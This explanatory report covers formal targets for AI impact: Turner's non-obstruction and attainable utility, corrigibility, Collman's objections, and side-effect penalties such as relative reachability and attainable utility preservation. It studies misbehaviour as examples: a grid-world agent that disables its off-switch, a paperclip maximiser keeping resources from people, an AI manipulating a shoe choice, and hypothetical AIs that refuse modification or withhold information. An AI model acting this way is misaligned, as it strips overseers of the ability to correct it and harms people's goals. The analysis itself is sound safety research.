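# Formal targets for the impact of AI: non-obstruction, empowerment and benefit

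## Impact, intent and attainable utility

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to. Researchers often judge a system by whether it is trying to do what its users or developers would want. One can also judge it by its effects on people. On that view, an AI is good if people do better with it than without it, or at least no worse, whatever its aims.

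Several proposals define mathematically what effect an AI should have on people, so that researchers can prove things about the definition or train an AI to meet it. Non-obstruction requires that the AI not make any goal harder for a person to reach. Empowerment requires that it expand what the person can bring about. Benefit is more demanding, because the person must end up better off, judged by their own goals or by some measure of wellbeing. Much of the vocabulary for comparing these targets comes from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who worked out in 2020 how to describe an AI by its effect on what people can achieve.

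### Aims and effects

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) reports that alignment commonly means getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. The definition describes intent alignment if the system only has to try, and impact alignment if it has to succeed.

Intent alignment and good impact can each occur without the other. Suppose a woman asks a digital assistant to get her to a hospital appointment. The assistant understands what she wants but relies on an outdated bus timetable, and she arrives too late. The assistant was intent aligned, because a system can have the right aims and still be ignorant or clumsy, but its impact was bad. Now suppose she uses a navigation program whose only objective is to send drivers past shops that pay for the traffic. The paying shops happen to lie along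 the fastest road, and she arrives early. The program's impact on that trip was good, although it was not trying to help her.

Outcomes are therefore poor evidence about aims. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses this point to object to outcome-based definitions of alignment. He argues that if every harmful result counts as proof of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test whether it applies. He points to negligence law, which judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time. Recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, likewise classify deceptive or unauthorised behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

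His main example is a hypothetical AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2000. This would have looked like aligned behaviour by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, then under a standard based on eventual consequences the system would become misaligned decades after it acted.

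This is a good argument against inferring aims from outcomes. It has less force against impact alignment itself, which concerns effects and can be true of something with no aims, such as a pocket calculator. But the difficulty about time still applies. Turner handles it by picking a period, such as a year, and counting what people can achieve within it. Someone has to choose that period, and the choice matters because an AI that looks helpful over one year could look ruinous over thirty.

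### No bad effects, or good ones?

Researchers who judge an AI by its effects disagree about how good those effects must be. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed in 2020 that an AI is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Turner's definition from the same year requires the AI's actual impact to match what people want, so that deploying it makes good things happen. Critch's definition is closer to Turner's because it requires an AI to "succeed" in doing what somebody wanted, and a machine that does nothing would not meet that requirement.

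Turner at first thought his term meant the same as Hubinger's. A commenter objected that a rock is aligned only in Hubinger's sense. It takes no actions that anyone would judge bad, but it also causes nothing good, which Turner's sense requires.

One defence of the weaker definition was that making good things happen is a matter of capability, and that alignment should cover only avoiding what people do not want. The division is not a clean one, because avoiding harm can also take a great deal of skill. For example, an AI that runs a power grid in midwinter would cause harm if it did nothing.

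Turner later restated the disagreement in terms of value gained and lost. His own impact alignment requires value to strictly rise, while non-obstruction requires only that it not fall. Hubinger's definition excludes actions that people would judge to lower value significantly, so it is close to non-obstruction. Hubinger also has people evaluate the AI's actions, whereas Turner evaluates the outcomes. Turner thought this difference might matter for proofs but seldom in practice.

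The split persists in current work under other names. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, use "positive alignment" for the properties people want an AI to have and "negative alignment" for those they do not want. They concede that a natural formalisation makes the two identical, since "if the AI does something, people want it done" is the contrapositive of "if people do not want something done, the AI does not do it". They say the difference lies in what developers check. Testing whether a system performs a fixed task well is usually easier than testing whether it avoids every way of going wrong, so a developer can make progress on positive alignment by raising a model's scores in mathematics, then find a setback in negative alignment because the model fabricates facts more often than its predecessors.

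However, neither of those two formulas excludes the rock. A rock does nothing, so it is trivially true that people want everything it does. Turner's definition needs the additional claim that something good happens which would not have happened otherwise, and testing that claim requires comparing the world with the AI to a world without it.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a related complaint about research priorities, which is that a system can become safer without becoming any better at helping people flourish. It compares this to psychology, where tools that diagnosed illness accurately could not by themselves establish what a good life is. The analogy proves little about AI, but the possibility is real, since Hubinger's definition gives developers no reason to build anything more helpful than a rock.

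### Goals, policies and attainable utility

To measure effects on people, Turner models the situation as a game in which a person and an AI take turns acting until the game reaches a final outcome. A goal in this model is a payoff function, P, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much someone with that goal would want it. For example, the goal "paint the walls blue" gives high numbers to outcomes with blue walls. P can be any goal the person might have, whether or not they actually have it.

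A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation that might come up. The human policy function, written pol, takes a goal and returns the policy that the person would follow if they had that goal. If the goal P is to have blue walls, pol(P) might consist of buying paint, moving the furniture and starting in the far corner. The policy includes the person's mistakes, so if they always underestimate how much paint a room needs, they will buy too little.

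The AI also has a policy, π. Unlike the person's policy, π does not take P as an input, because the AI has a single way of behaving and the person's goal is private. In this model, the goal can influence the AI only through the AI's responses to what the person says and does.

Attainable utility is the payoff that the person can expect for a given goal, from a given starting point, when the AI behaves as it does and the person behaves as they would. To calculate it, one starts at some state s, lets the AI follow π and the person follow pol(P), and averages the payoffs of the possible outcomes z according to their probabilities:

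V_P(s | π) = Σ_z Pr(z | s, π, pol(P)) × P(z)

P both scores the outcomes and, through pol(P), determines the person's behaviour. V therefore measures how well the person would do if they wanted P and acted on it, rather than how an onlooker who favoured P would rate the results.

Take the walls again, with a payoff of 1 for a blue room, 0.5 for a half-blue room and 0 for a room without any blue. Left alone, the person finishes the room with probability 0.4, gets halfway with probability 0.4 and never starts with probability 0.2. Their attainable utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If switching on a household robot changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, attainable utility rises to 0.8. Turner calls the difference the AI's impact on that goal:

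V_P(on | π) − V_P(off | π)

Here "on" means that the person has activated the AI, and "off" means that they have not. The off state is the baseline for measuring the AI's effect. Repeating the calculation for many goals gives what Turner calls the attainable utility landscape, a profile of how well the person could get each thing they might want.

"Attainable utility" had an earlier technical meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines it as the most reward that the AI itself could collect, under some reward function, if it acted optimally from then on. The later version applies to a person instead of the AI, and it assumes the person will act as they can be expected to, not optimally. An opportunity that only a perfect planner could use therefore adds nothing to an ordinary person's attainable utility.

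The model rests on assumptions that Turner does not regard as realistic. Nobody can write down pol for a real person, and he offers it as a tool for thinking rather than something to program into a machine. People also don't have one fixed payoff function. Großmann warns of what he calls performative target shift, in which an AI's behaviour could change the values by which people later judge it. For example, everyday contact with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. The formula holds P constant when comparing on with off, so it has no term for a goal that the AI has altered.

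### Why anyone would settle for less than benefit

If designers knew a person's goal, they could simply require the AI to raise attainable utility for that goal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who discussed the proposal with Turner, described how one gets from there to weaker targets in three steps:

1. Make AI that is good for our goals. But nobody knows quite what those goals are, or how to program them into a machine.
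2. Make AI that would be good whatever our goals turned out to be. But then the AI has to infer the goals, and nobody knows how to get it to do that well.
3. Make AI that preserves our options and leaves us in control of which goals get pursued.

The first retreat reduces what the designers need to know but not what the AI has to deliver, since an AI that is good for every goal a person might have is also good for the one they do have. Only the third step makes the AI's task smaller, and it also weakens the guarantee to the person, who may keep every option and still not get what they wanted. Shah regarded non-obstruction as one way to formalise this last step, though he thought "preserve our option value" was the better description. He preferred to ask for an AI that is good, rather than merely not bad, where that was feasible.

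Turner and colleagues found some evidence that it is possible to protect options without knowing which of them matter. They trained programs to do simple tasks in small grid worlds, each of which offered an opportunity to cause trouble. In one, a program could permanently push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal. They subtracted a penalty from the program's reward whenever an action, compared with doing nothing at that step, changed the program's ability to earn reward under a set of randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The penalty added up the sizes of these changes. The auxiliary functions contained no information about crates or damage, but programs with the penalty could still complete the crate task without the irreversible push, and as few as five functions were enough.

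Their explanation is that abilities tend to go together. A broken machine or an injured worker interferes with many objectives, probably including the one the designers had in mind, so an AI that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives will often protect its ability to pursue the right one too. The results had limits. In the grid world about shutdown, the version of the program that learned without a model of its surroundings still disabled its off-switch. Its penalty was calculated only one step ahead, and after one step of inaction the program would still be running and able to disable the switch on the next move, so disabling it immediately barely registered as a change. A more important limit for people is that the method protected only the program's own abilities. An AI could keep all of its own options open while closing someone else's, which is a reason to consider the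 version of attainable utility that includes a person.

### Four assistants and three goals

A small example, invented for this report along with its numbers, makes the targets easier to compare. A person might have any of three goals, A, B or C, and in fact has C. Each goal is worth 1 if the person reaches it and 0 if they do not, so attainable utility is the probability of reaching it. The person could switch on any of four assistants.

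| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C (the person's actual goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Idle assistant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| General helper | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Single-goal assistant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Trade-off assistant | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The 0.7 under goal A for the general helper means that a person who wanted A and pursued it in their usual way, with that assistant running, would reach it seven times in ten. The numbers in a row need not add up to 1, because each assumes the person wants something different. The last column shows this person's real prospects, while the other two show what their prospects would have been if they had wanted something else.

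## Non-obstruction: not making any goal harder to reach

Designers who cannot find out what a person wants can still try to build an AI that gets in the way of nothing the person might want. Turner turned this idea into a definition in November 2020. Take a set S of goals that the person might have. An AI with policy π is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every goal P in S,

V_P(on | π) ≥ V_P(off | π)

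An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on does not lower what the person can expect to achieve, whichever of those goals they have. This must hold for each goal separately, so a large gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another.

Turner would accept a very small loss, ε, on each goal, because otherwise an AI might fail the condition just by using electricity. He also excludes silly goals, such as wanting nobody ever to activate an AI, which every AI obstructs as soon as it is on. He adds that, strictly, the condition should hold at every later point in the game as well as at activation, because an average taken at the start can hide bad behaviour in rare situations.

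Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive depends heavily on the choice of S. The definition protects the person's actual goal only if that goal is in the set, which is a reason to make the set wide. But every added goal is another inequality for the AI to satisfy, so fewer AIs pass. Some goals are also ones that nobody would want to protect. Turner imagines an AI that helps people paint things blue, gathers resources for many of their other projects and blocks anyone who wants to commit torture. This AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set that leaves torture out, even though it obstructs the torturer.

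### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner's smallest example is a game with three possible endings, in which the person gets pancakes, donuts or dogs. The person moves first by switching an AI on or leaving it off. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs, because they cannot make pancakes on their own. If they switch it on, the AI picks one of the three endings.

Suppose three people might play, with made-up payoffs. The first values pancakes at 1, donuts at 0.5 and dogs at 0. The second values donuts at 1, pancakes at 0.5 and dogs at 0. The third values dogs at 1, donuts at 0.5 and pancakes at 0. Each picks the best ending they can reach.

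| | Likes pancakes best | Likes donuts best | Likes dogs best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI on, chooses pancakes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI on, chooses donuts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI on, chooses dogs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every version of the AI makes somebody worse off than they would be without it. Even the pancake version, which provides something nobody could get alone, obstructs two of the three. No other choice of ending would avoid this, because the donut lover and the dog lover can each get their favourite ending without the AI, and a single ending cannot be the favourite of both. Once the AI is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the person wanted, so the result is good only if the designers guessed the right ending in advance.

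This looks like a problem for the whole definition, because an AI has one policy, which cannot take the person's private goal as an input, yet it must avoid obstructing people who want different things. Turner answers that the person's own policy does depend on their goal, and the AI can leave them enough control for that to affect the outcome. In a modified game, the AI makes pancakes, sets them out beside the donuts and the dogs, and lets the person choose among them. All three people now get a payoff of 1. The AI behaves the same way in each case, and the outcomes differ because of the person's last move. Similarly, an AI that gave someone money and then shut itself down could help them achieve P or the opposite of P, as long as they spent the money sensibly.

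An AI could do more than this by responding to instructions. Turner describes a version of the game in which the person takes an action and announces the goal they want served on every turn. The AI then takes the best action for that goal, given how the person will behave. Although the AI follows this single policy whatever the goal, in theory it serves the vast majority of goals as well as any AI could. This assumes that people can announce a payoff function and that the AI can work out the best action for it. Turner expects that in practice there will be a trade-off between how strongly an AI serves some goals and how many others it leaves unobstructed.

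Giving the person the last move achieves little if the AI determines how they use it. Turner gives the example of someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up buying blue ones, whatever colour they would have preferred at the start. That person has probably been manipulated, and the AI has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had. The definition needs no separate rule against this, because V measures the purchase against the person's original goal, so attainable utility falls if they wanted another colour. However, the definition excludes only harmful manipulation, so an AI could still steer someone who does not care about colour towards blue shoes without lowering their attainable utility.

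### Five grades of impact

Non-obstruction is one of five grades that Turner uses to describe an AI's effect on a single goal P, with the human policy function held fixed. In the table, π′ stands for any policy the AI could have followed.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Maximally impact aligned | V_P(on \| π) = max over π′ of V_P(on \| π′) |
| Impact aligned | V_P(on \| π) > V_P(off \| π) |
| Non-obstructive | V_P(on \| π) ≥ V_P(off \| π) |
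| Impact unaligned | V_P(on \| π) < V_P(off \| π) |
| Maximally impact unaligned | V_P(on \| π) = min over π′ of V_P(on \| π′) |

An AI that raises attainable utility for P does not lower it, so every impact-aligned policy is also non-obstructive. Non-obstruction adds only the case in which the person does just as well with the AI as without it. Because an AI can meet this standard without improving anything, Turner calls it a weak form of impact alignment.

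The two maximal grades compare the AI with other ways it could have behaved, whereas the three in the middle compare it with the off state. A maximally aligned AI may therefore bring a person no gain, or even leave them worse off. The AI that always chooses dogs is maximally impact aligned with the dog lover's goal because no other policy would do better for them, but it is not impact aligned with that goal because the dog lover could have had dogs anyway. If the goal is that nobody ever activate an AI, every policy does equally badly once the AI is on, so each is both the best and the worst available, and all of them are worse than leaving the AI off.

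All five grades depend on what would happen, regardless of what the AI was trying to do. A friendly AI would count as obstructive if activating it accidentally set off a nuclear bomb. For the same reason, the grades can also apply to other decisions, such as hiring somebody.

### The four assistants

Let S contain the three goals A, B and C from the numerical example. Each assistant's impact on each goal is the value in its row minus the value in the row for no AI.

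| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C (actual goal) | Non-obstructive on S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| General helper | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Single-goal assistant | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.75 | No |
| Trade-off assistant | −0.01 | +0.35 | +0.75 | No, unless ε is at least 0.01 |

The idle assistant passes because it changes nothing. The general helper also passes, and it is impact aligned with A and B. But this person wants C, and their chance of getting it stays at 0.2. The definition therefore includes two assistants that don't help this person and excludes the two that would have raised their chance to 0.95.

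The argument against the single-goal assistant is that its designers may not know that the person's goal is C. If the person had wanted A, activating the assistant would have cut their chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. Turner similarly judges that an AI dictator faithful to the values people hold when it takes over would obstruct most goals, even though it serves the one it started with. People who later came to want something else would have no way to get it.

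Rejecting the trade-off assistant is harder to defend, because it fails over a loss of one percentage point on a goal the person does not have. Joe Collman objects that the definition forbids accepting small losses in exchange for large gains. A tolerance of 0.01 would let this assistant pass, but someone would then have to decide how large a loss counts as small. Narrowing S would also change the result. If S contained only B and C, the trade-off assistant would be non-obstructive, and if it contained only C, the single-goal assistant would be too. But designers who could safely narrow S that far would already know what the person wants.

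### Average power

Turner defines a person's power as their average ability to achieve goals drawn from some probability distribution. If D(P) is the probability of goal P, then power with the AI on is the sum over all goals of D(P) × V_P(on | π), and power with it off is the same sum using V_P(off | π). Non-obstruction on S guarantees that power does not fall, whatever distribution over S one picks. The proof takes two lines:

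1. For every P in S, D(P) ≥ 0 and V_P(on | π) − V_P(off | π) ≥ 0.
2. So Σ_P D(P) × [V_P(on | π) − V_P(off | π)] ≥ 0, which means that power with the AI on is at least as great as power with it off.

The proof does not depend on how likely a person is to have each goal. This is useful because nobody knows those probabilities, and the guarantee holds even if a designer gets them badly wrong.

The converse fails for any one ordinary distribution, as the trade-off assistant shows. If A, B and C are equally likely, the assistant raises average power from about 0.47 to 0.83, yet it obstructs A. It lowers average power only if A has more than 97% of the probability. To recover non-obstruction from averages, one has to require that average power not fall under any distribution over S, including the one that makes A certain. Under that distribution, average power is the attainable utility for A, which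 the assistant lowers by 0.01.

The single-goal assistant lowers average power from about 0.47 to 0.38 when the goals are equally likely, but it raises the average once C has a probability above 0.4. Someone who gave C a probability of 0.5 and cared only about the average would therefore switch the assistant on. Non-obstruction forbids this however likely C is, unless A and B are dropped from the set of goals. This is a cautious standard, and if the person does want C, following it means they go without the assistant's help.

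Turner conjectures that when an AI's impact is catastrophic, this tends to be because the AI sought power. If so, an AI that is non-obstructive for a broad enough set of goals is probably not catastrophic, because it is not taking power from people. The two-line proof supports only the part about average power. The rest depends on the conjecture, and on S being broad enough to include what people care about.

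### The graph and its peaks

Turner draws the attainable utility landscape as a graph, with goals along the horizontal axis and the person's attainable utility on the vertical. One line shows how well the person could do at each goal with the AI off. He draws it nearly flat because people who try can make some progress towards most goals, though it rises slightly at human values. A second line shows how well the person could do with the AI on. The AI is non-obstructive for the goals where the second line is at or above the first.

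Each point on the off line belongs to a different hypothetical future, in which the person has a particular goal and acts on it. A flat line therefore means that the person could still pursue many different goals, not that one future would suit everybody moderately well.

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. A person who wanted paperclips would do better with it than they ever could alone, so the on line has a tall peak at that goal. The line drops to nearly zero everywhere else, because almost any other project needs materials, energy or freedom of action that the AI is using for paperclips, and a capable enough AI will not let the person take them back. Turner thinks that most policies that maximise a reward would have this effect. The designers of such an AI would get a good result only if they put the peak exactly on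 what people want, since a near miss would leave people where the line is close to zero.

The size of the drop depends on the person as well as the AI. If people were far more intelligent than the paperclip maximiser, activating it might hardly affect them, because they could work around it. So an AI that is harmless to capable people might obstruct less capable ones, even if it behaves the same way.

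Turner measures an AI's total impact by the area between the two lines. An AI that helped with every goal would have a large impact but would still be non-obstructive, because non-obstruction counts only losses and puts no limit on how much an AI may help. The penalty that Turner and colleagues used in their grid worlds was stricter in that it also counted gains in ability.

### Why people want to be able to correct an AI

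Turner defined non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigibility. He calls an AI corrigible if it lets people modify its policy and does not manipulate them. He thinks both conditions are needed. Being able to correct an AI does little good if the AI can talk people into the corrections it prefers, and an AI that never manipulates anyone might still refuse to be shut down.

Designers do not know exactly what people want, so they need an AI that works out well for many goals, or at least obstructs none of them. A practical way to get one is to make the AI corrigible, so that people can change it when it starts doing something unwelcome. What counts as unwelcome depends on their goal, and they are much better placed to act on that goal than an AI whose designers had to guess it. Corrigibility is therefore a means to non-obstruction, which is a hedge against not knowing what people want.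 Designers also get more than one chance, because they can switch off a slightly wrong first AI and build a better one if nobody else interferes.

Turner treats other safety strategies as further ways to avoid an AI that makes one goal easy to reach and the rest hard. An AI with good intentions tries to help with whatever goal people have. Low-impact methods limit how far the AI pushes attainable utility below what it would be with the AI off, and mild optimisation keeps the AI from steering the future too hard towards any one outcome.

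In Turner's view, satisfactory corrigibility generally implies non-obstruction, because an AI that leaves people much worse off merely by being on is not corrigible enough. The word "satisfactory" matters because an AI can be corrigible by his definition and still do harm. Turner gives the example of an AI that hurts one random person each day, does nothing else and never resists being shut down. Its first victim is worse off however quickly people shut it down. He also makes an exception for an AI that acts too fast to correct. Such an AI might have no inclination to resist or manipulate anyone and still finish doing the damage before people could intervene. Corrigibility does not protect people in that case, but non-obstruction would, because it depends on the result and not on whether people were allowed to change it.

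Non-obstruction does not imply corrigibility either. An AI could hide, compensate people for the little energy it used and destroy itself once they had built a friendly AI. It would leave people no worse off, even though they could not correct it. Another AI could greatly expand what people can do and let them decide their own future, but refuse all modification. Turner thinks it would be odd to complain that this AI was incorrigible. He would still build one that people can modify, because nobody can be confident in advance that an AI will be as good for people's goals as its designers hope. The model takes an AI's effects on those goals as given, but in practice designers may be wrong about them, and people may then need to correct the AI.

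Shah thought this account understated the value of corrigibility. If an AI moves slowly enough, people can not only prevent harm but also keep correcting the AI until it actively helps them. He pointed to a formal model of misalignment in which a slow, correctable AI increases people's utility if they follow the right strategy. Turner agreed that something like this probably holds in many cases, but wanted to know how much it depends on people's intelligence and on which goals are in the set. For example, non-obstruction allows the general helper to leave C at 0.2 for ever, but a person who could repeatedly correct it might turn it into an assistant that helps with C.

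### A tool for analysis

Turner's inequality describes what would actually happen if people switched the AI on. In his model, the AI need not represent the person or have accurate beliefs about the world. He does not propose training an AI to satisfy the inequality, because that would require the human policy function, which nobody can write down. He compared the inequality to Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move but are not a plan for getting to the Moon.

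Used this way, the definition gives researchers something to prove theorems about. Turner asked whether one could show that an AI is very likely to be non-obstructive under conservative assumptions about how capable people are, and whether some conditions make non-obstruction impossible for most goals. The game of pancakes, donuts and dogs suggests one such condition. Suppose the AI's chosen outcome does not depend on the person at all, and S contains two goals with different best endings. If a person with either goal would reach its best ending without the AI, the AI must obstruct at least one of the two goals. An entry described in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* derives non-obstruction for a range of objectives from the assumptions that the person calls for shutdown when in danger and that the AI obeys.

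## Objections to non-obstruction: baseline, human error and trade-offs

Judging whether an AI obstructs anyone requires knowing what would have happened without it and how people would have pursued goals they may not have, both of which are hard to determine. In a detailed response to Turner's proposal, Joe Collman argued that the definition mishandles both and is also too strict about small losses. Turner accepted some of these objections and disputed the rest.

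### What happens without the AI

Suppose a hostile AI is about to destroy everything people care about, whatever happens. If a new AI stays off, attainable utility is zero for every goal. Any new AI passes the test against that baseline, even one that kills everybody itself, because it cannot reduce attainable utility below zero.

The verdicts on the four assistants depend heavily on the baseline. The single-goal assistant failed because it made A and B harder to reach. If the person's chances without any AI were zero, the same assistant would pass without behaving any differently, because it would raise the chances of reaching all three goals. The person would indeed lose nothing by switching it on, but the comparison would not help designers tell a good AI from a terrible one.

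Another commenter pointed out that if the AI fails to start, most users will reboot it, so the world in which it is "off" soon contains the same AI. A person who always rebooted the single-goal assistant would have chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95 whether or not it started the first time. Its measured impact would be zero on every goal, so it would pass. One could instead assume that the reboot fails too, but then the baseline depends on whether the person tries a third time, and so on until they give up.

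Turner replied that the off state should mean what people could reasonably achieve with their own power, without switching on a similar AI, over a limited time such as a month. This excludes the endless rebooting and any catastrophe that would come later. He agreed that a world which a second AI is about to destroy is a silly baseline.

One drawback of the time limit is that an AI whose damage takes two years to appear looks harmless over a month. Collman also doubted that anyone could define the sensible baseline cleanly. A world without any powerful optimiser is much harder to specify than a world without one particular AI, since people who gradually enhanced and connected their own brains might become such an optimiser.

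Collman gave an example of what could go wrong even if someone did specify the baseline. Suppose AI X only has to beat a modest baseline in which no powerful optimiser exists. X lets somebody build a second AI, Y, which serves a narrow set of goals extremely well and everything else just well enough to beat the baseline. Y then takes steps that people cannot reverse. X must still satisfy non-obstruction, and undoing Y's work would hurt anyone who has the goals Y favours. X must therefore protect Y's work or shut down, even if it could undo that work. He concluded that if designers want an AI to beat some moderate standard for every goal, they should state that standard directly.

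Turner conceded that several AIs could each be non-obstructive and still together push the world in a bad direction. He did not think this problem was specific to his definition, because many properties of parts do not carry over to the whole.

### People who make mistakes

Collman argued that the human policy function causes trouble whether one assumes that people are competent or not.

If the definition assumes that people act competently, an AI can satisfy it and still harm people who make mistakes. For example, an AI might replace a slow, safe road with a fast one along the edge of a cliff. A perfect driver would arrive sooner, so under this definition the AI has obstructed nobody, even though real drivers go over the edge. Collman added that if people could be trusted to pursue any goal without catastrophic errors, there would not be much of an alignment problem to solve.

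The other difficulty arises because Turner's definition includes people's mistakes. Collman expects people to become very good at optimising before they become good at choosing what to optimise for. In his deliberately silly example, people release a powerful AI too early and it creates a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. People with many different goals would all make this error and end up in the same world, which would be superb for the enthusiasts and bad for everybody else.

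Now suppose people could switch on a second, non-obstructive AI before this happens. This AI must leave the hairstyle enthusiast at least as well off as the mistake would have. If the best possible hairstyle utopia requires an early start, the AI has to support one before people have had time to think about what they want. It cannot warn them, because they would then change course and the enthusiast would end up worse off. It may even have to make the outcome irreversible while they are still heading for it. People with other goals would do somewhat better than without the AI, but much worse than they could have if it had warned them.

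Turner disagreed that the baseline would have such a tall peak, because it does not describe a single default future that everybody shares. He thought that people with different goals would generally find reasonable ways to pursue them. Another commenter suggested that if people are likely to aim badly at every goal, the errors might leave the landscape roughly flat. Collman answered that the mistakes would then have to do about as much harm for every goal, which he thought hugely unlikely. His argument works as long as people make the same bad mistake across some group of goals.

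He also objected to Turner's example of the AI that gives someone money and shuts down. Suppose a person who wants the opposite of P uses software with a hidden fault that drops minus signs, and so works towards P by accident. The money then makes things worse for them. The AI could tell everyone to stop and check their software, but the delay might leave a person who wants P somewhat worse off.

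Turner agreed that people can defeat themselves in this way, but he had not claimed that money would help under every possible human policy. He also did not see what one could learn about real systems from strange pairings of people and AIs, since the users of real systems are mostly competent at the things that matter to them. More broadly, he defended non-obstruction as only a tool for analysis.

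That defence works against anyone who wants to program the inequality into a machine, but it is less convincing as an answer to the hairstyle example. This is because Turner also suggested that broad non-obstruction is at least as good as literal corrigibility, and the AI in the example passes his test by stopping people from correcting a mistake. How much this matters depends on how often people would make large, shared errors without the AI's help. A guarantee is most valuable to people who do make such errors, but neither of them had evidence about how common the errors would be.

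### No goal may lose

Collman's last complaint applies even if everyone is competent. With eleven possible goals, one AI might add 1 to attainable utility for one goal and change nothing else, while a second AI might subtract 1 for one goal and add 10 for each of the other ten. The total gain is 1 for the first AI and 99 for the second, but only the first is non-obstructive. Collman thought that giving an AI an incentive to choose the first pattern was asking for trouble.

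The same rule can prevent an AI from telling people something they would want to know. Suppose a person wants either P or Q but cannot yet tell which, and their current plan suits Q. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q, while for P the current plan is only 40% as good as the new one. If each goal is equally likely and the better plan for each counts as 1, switching plans raises the person's average from 0.7 to 0.995. Almost anyone in that position would want to hear about the new plan, but the AI cannot mention it because doing so would lower attainable utility for Q from 1 to 0.99.

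Collman considered comparing the AI with a baseline in which people already know everything the AI knows, so that it would gain nothing by withholding information. He later dropped the idea because people without the AI would not really have that knowledge. The AI would be planning around people more capable than the real ones, as it was on the cliff road.

After discussing the problem, he and Turner agreed on a margin. Turner suggested that the definition should tolerate small losses, and Collman put this as a requirement that the AI preserve at least 98% of what people could have achieved without it, for every goal in the set:

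V_P(on | π) ≥ 0.98 × V_P(off | π)

| | Share of baseline kept for A | Share kept for B | Share kept for C | Passes at 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| General helper | 117% | 117% | 100% | Yes |
| Single-goal assistant | 17% | 17% | 475% | No |
| Trade-off assistant | 98.3% | 158% | 475% | Yes |

The trade-off assistant now passes, because 0.59 divided by 0.6 is about 98.3%. The AI with a better plan may now mention it. In the hairstyle utopia, the margin could also let an AI give people time to reflect, as long as the enthusiast could still get nearly everything afterwards. Collman thought that even a few thousand years of reflection would probably reduce what people could eventually achieve by less than 2%.

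The margin does not settle every trade-off. The AI that subtracts 1 from one goal and adds 10 to the others passes only if the losing goal started at 50 or more. Percentages also make sense only if the payoff scale has a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to the payoff of every outcome would not change what anybody prefers, but it would raise the baseline for A from 0.6 to 100.6 and the single-goal assistant's result from 0.1 to 100.1, so the assistant would keep 99.5% of the baseline and pass. Small losses can accumulate too. If people replace their AI repeatedly and compare each new one with the world its predecessor left behind, 35 replacements could each keep 98% of the previous payoff and together leave less than half of the original payoff.

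Collman wanted to calculate the right margin for a given set of goals but did not see how. He had first proposed that the AI maximise total attainable utility across the set, which would have allowed any trade-off that increased the total. He later rejected this because the result would look nothing like corrigibility.

### Penalties that need no model of a person

To check either version of the inequality, an AI would have to predict how people would pursue every goal. Researchers had already tried the easier approach of penalising an AI for changing what it could do itself.

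Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent its ordinary reward minus a penalty for moving the world away from some baseline state. One obvious penalty would measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But if the agent has broken a vase, it can never get back, and it might as well break a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

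d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as x takes longer to reach and is 0 if x is unreachable. Because of the maximum, the penalty includes only losses of reachability. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

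Attainable utility preservation, the method behind the grid-world penalty that Turner and colleagues tested, builds on this idea but replaces states with auxiliary reward functions. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)]

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function i if it took action a now and acted optimally afterwards, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, and each has a Q-value of 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 8 and 11 alters the agent's abilities by 2 + 1 = 3 out of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.1.

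Turner and colleagues usually generated 30 auxiliary functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. In most of their grid worlds, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode and reduced every Q_i to zero. The fraction in the formula then equals 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

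Both methods need a baseline, which gives designers much the same difficulty it gave Turner. The two groups compared three baselines in worlds built to expose bad incentives.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Rescues a vase from the belt for a reward, then puts it back to break |
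| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent did nothing at this step | Leaves the sushi alone and keeps the vase safe |

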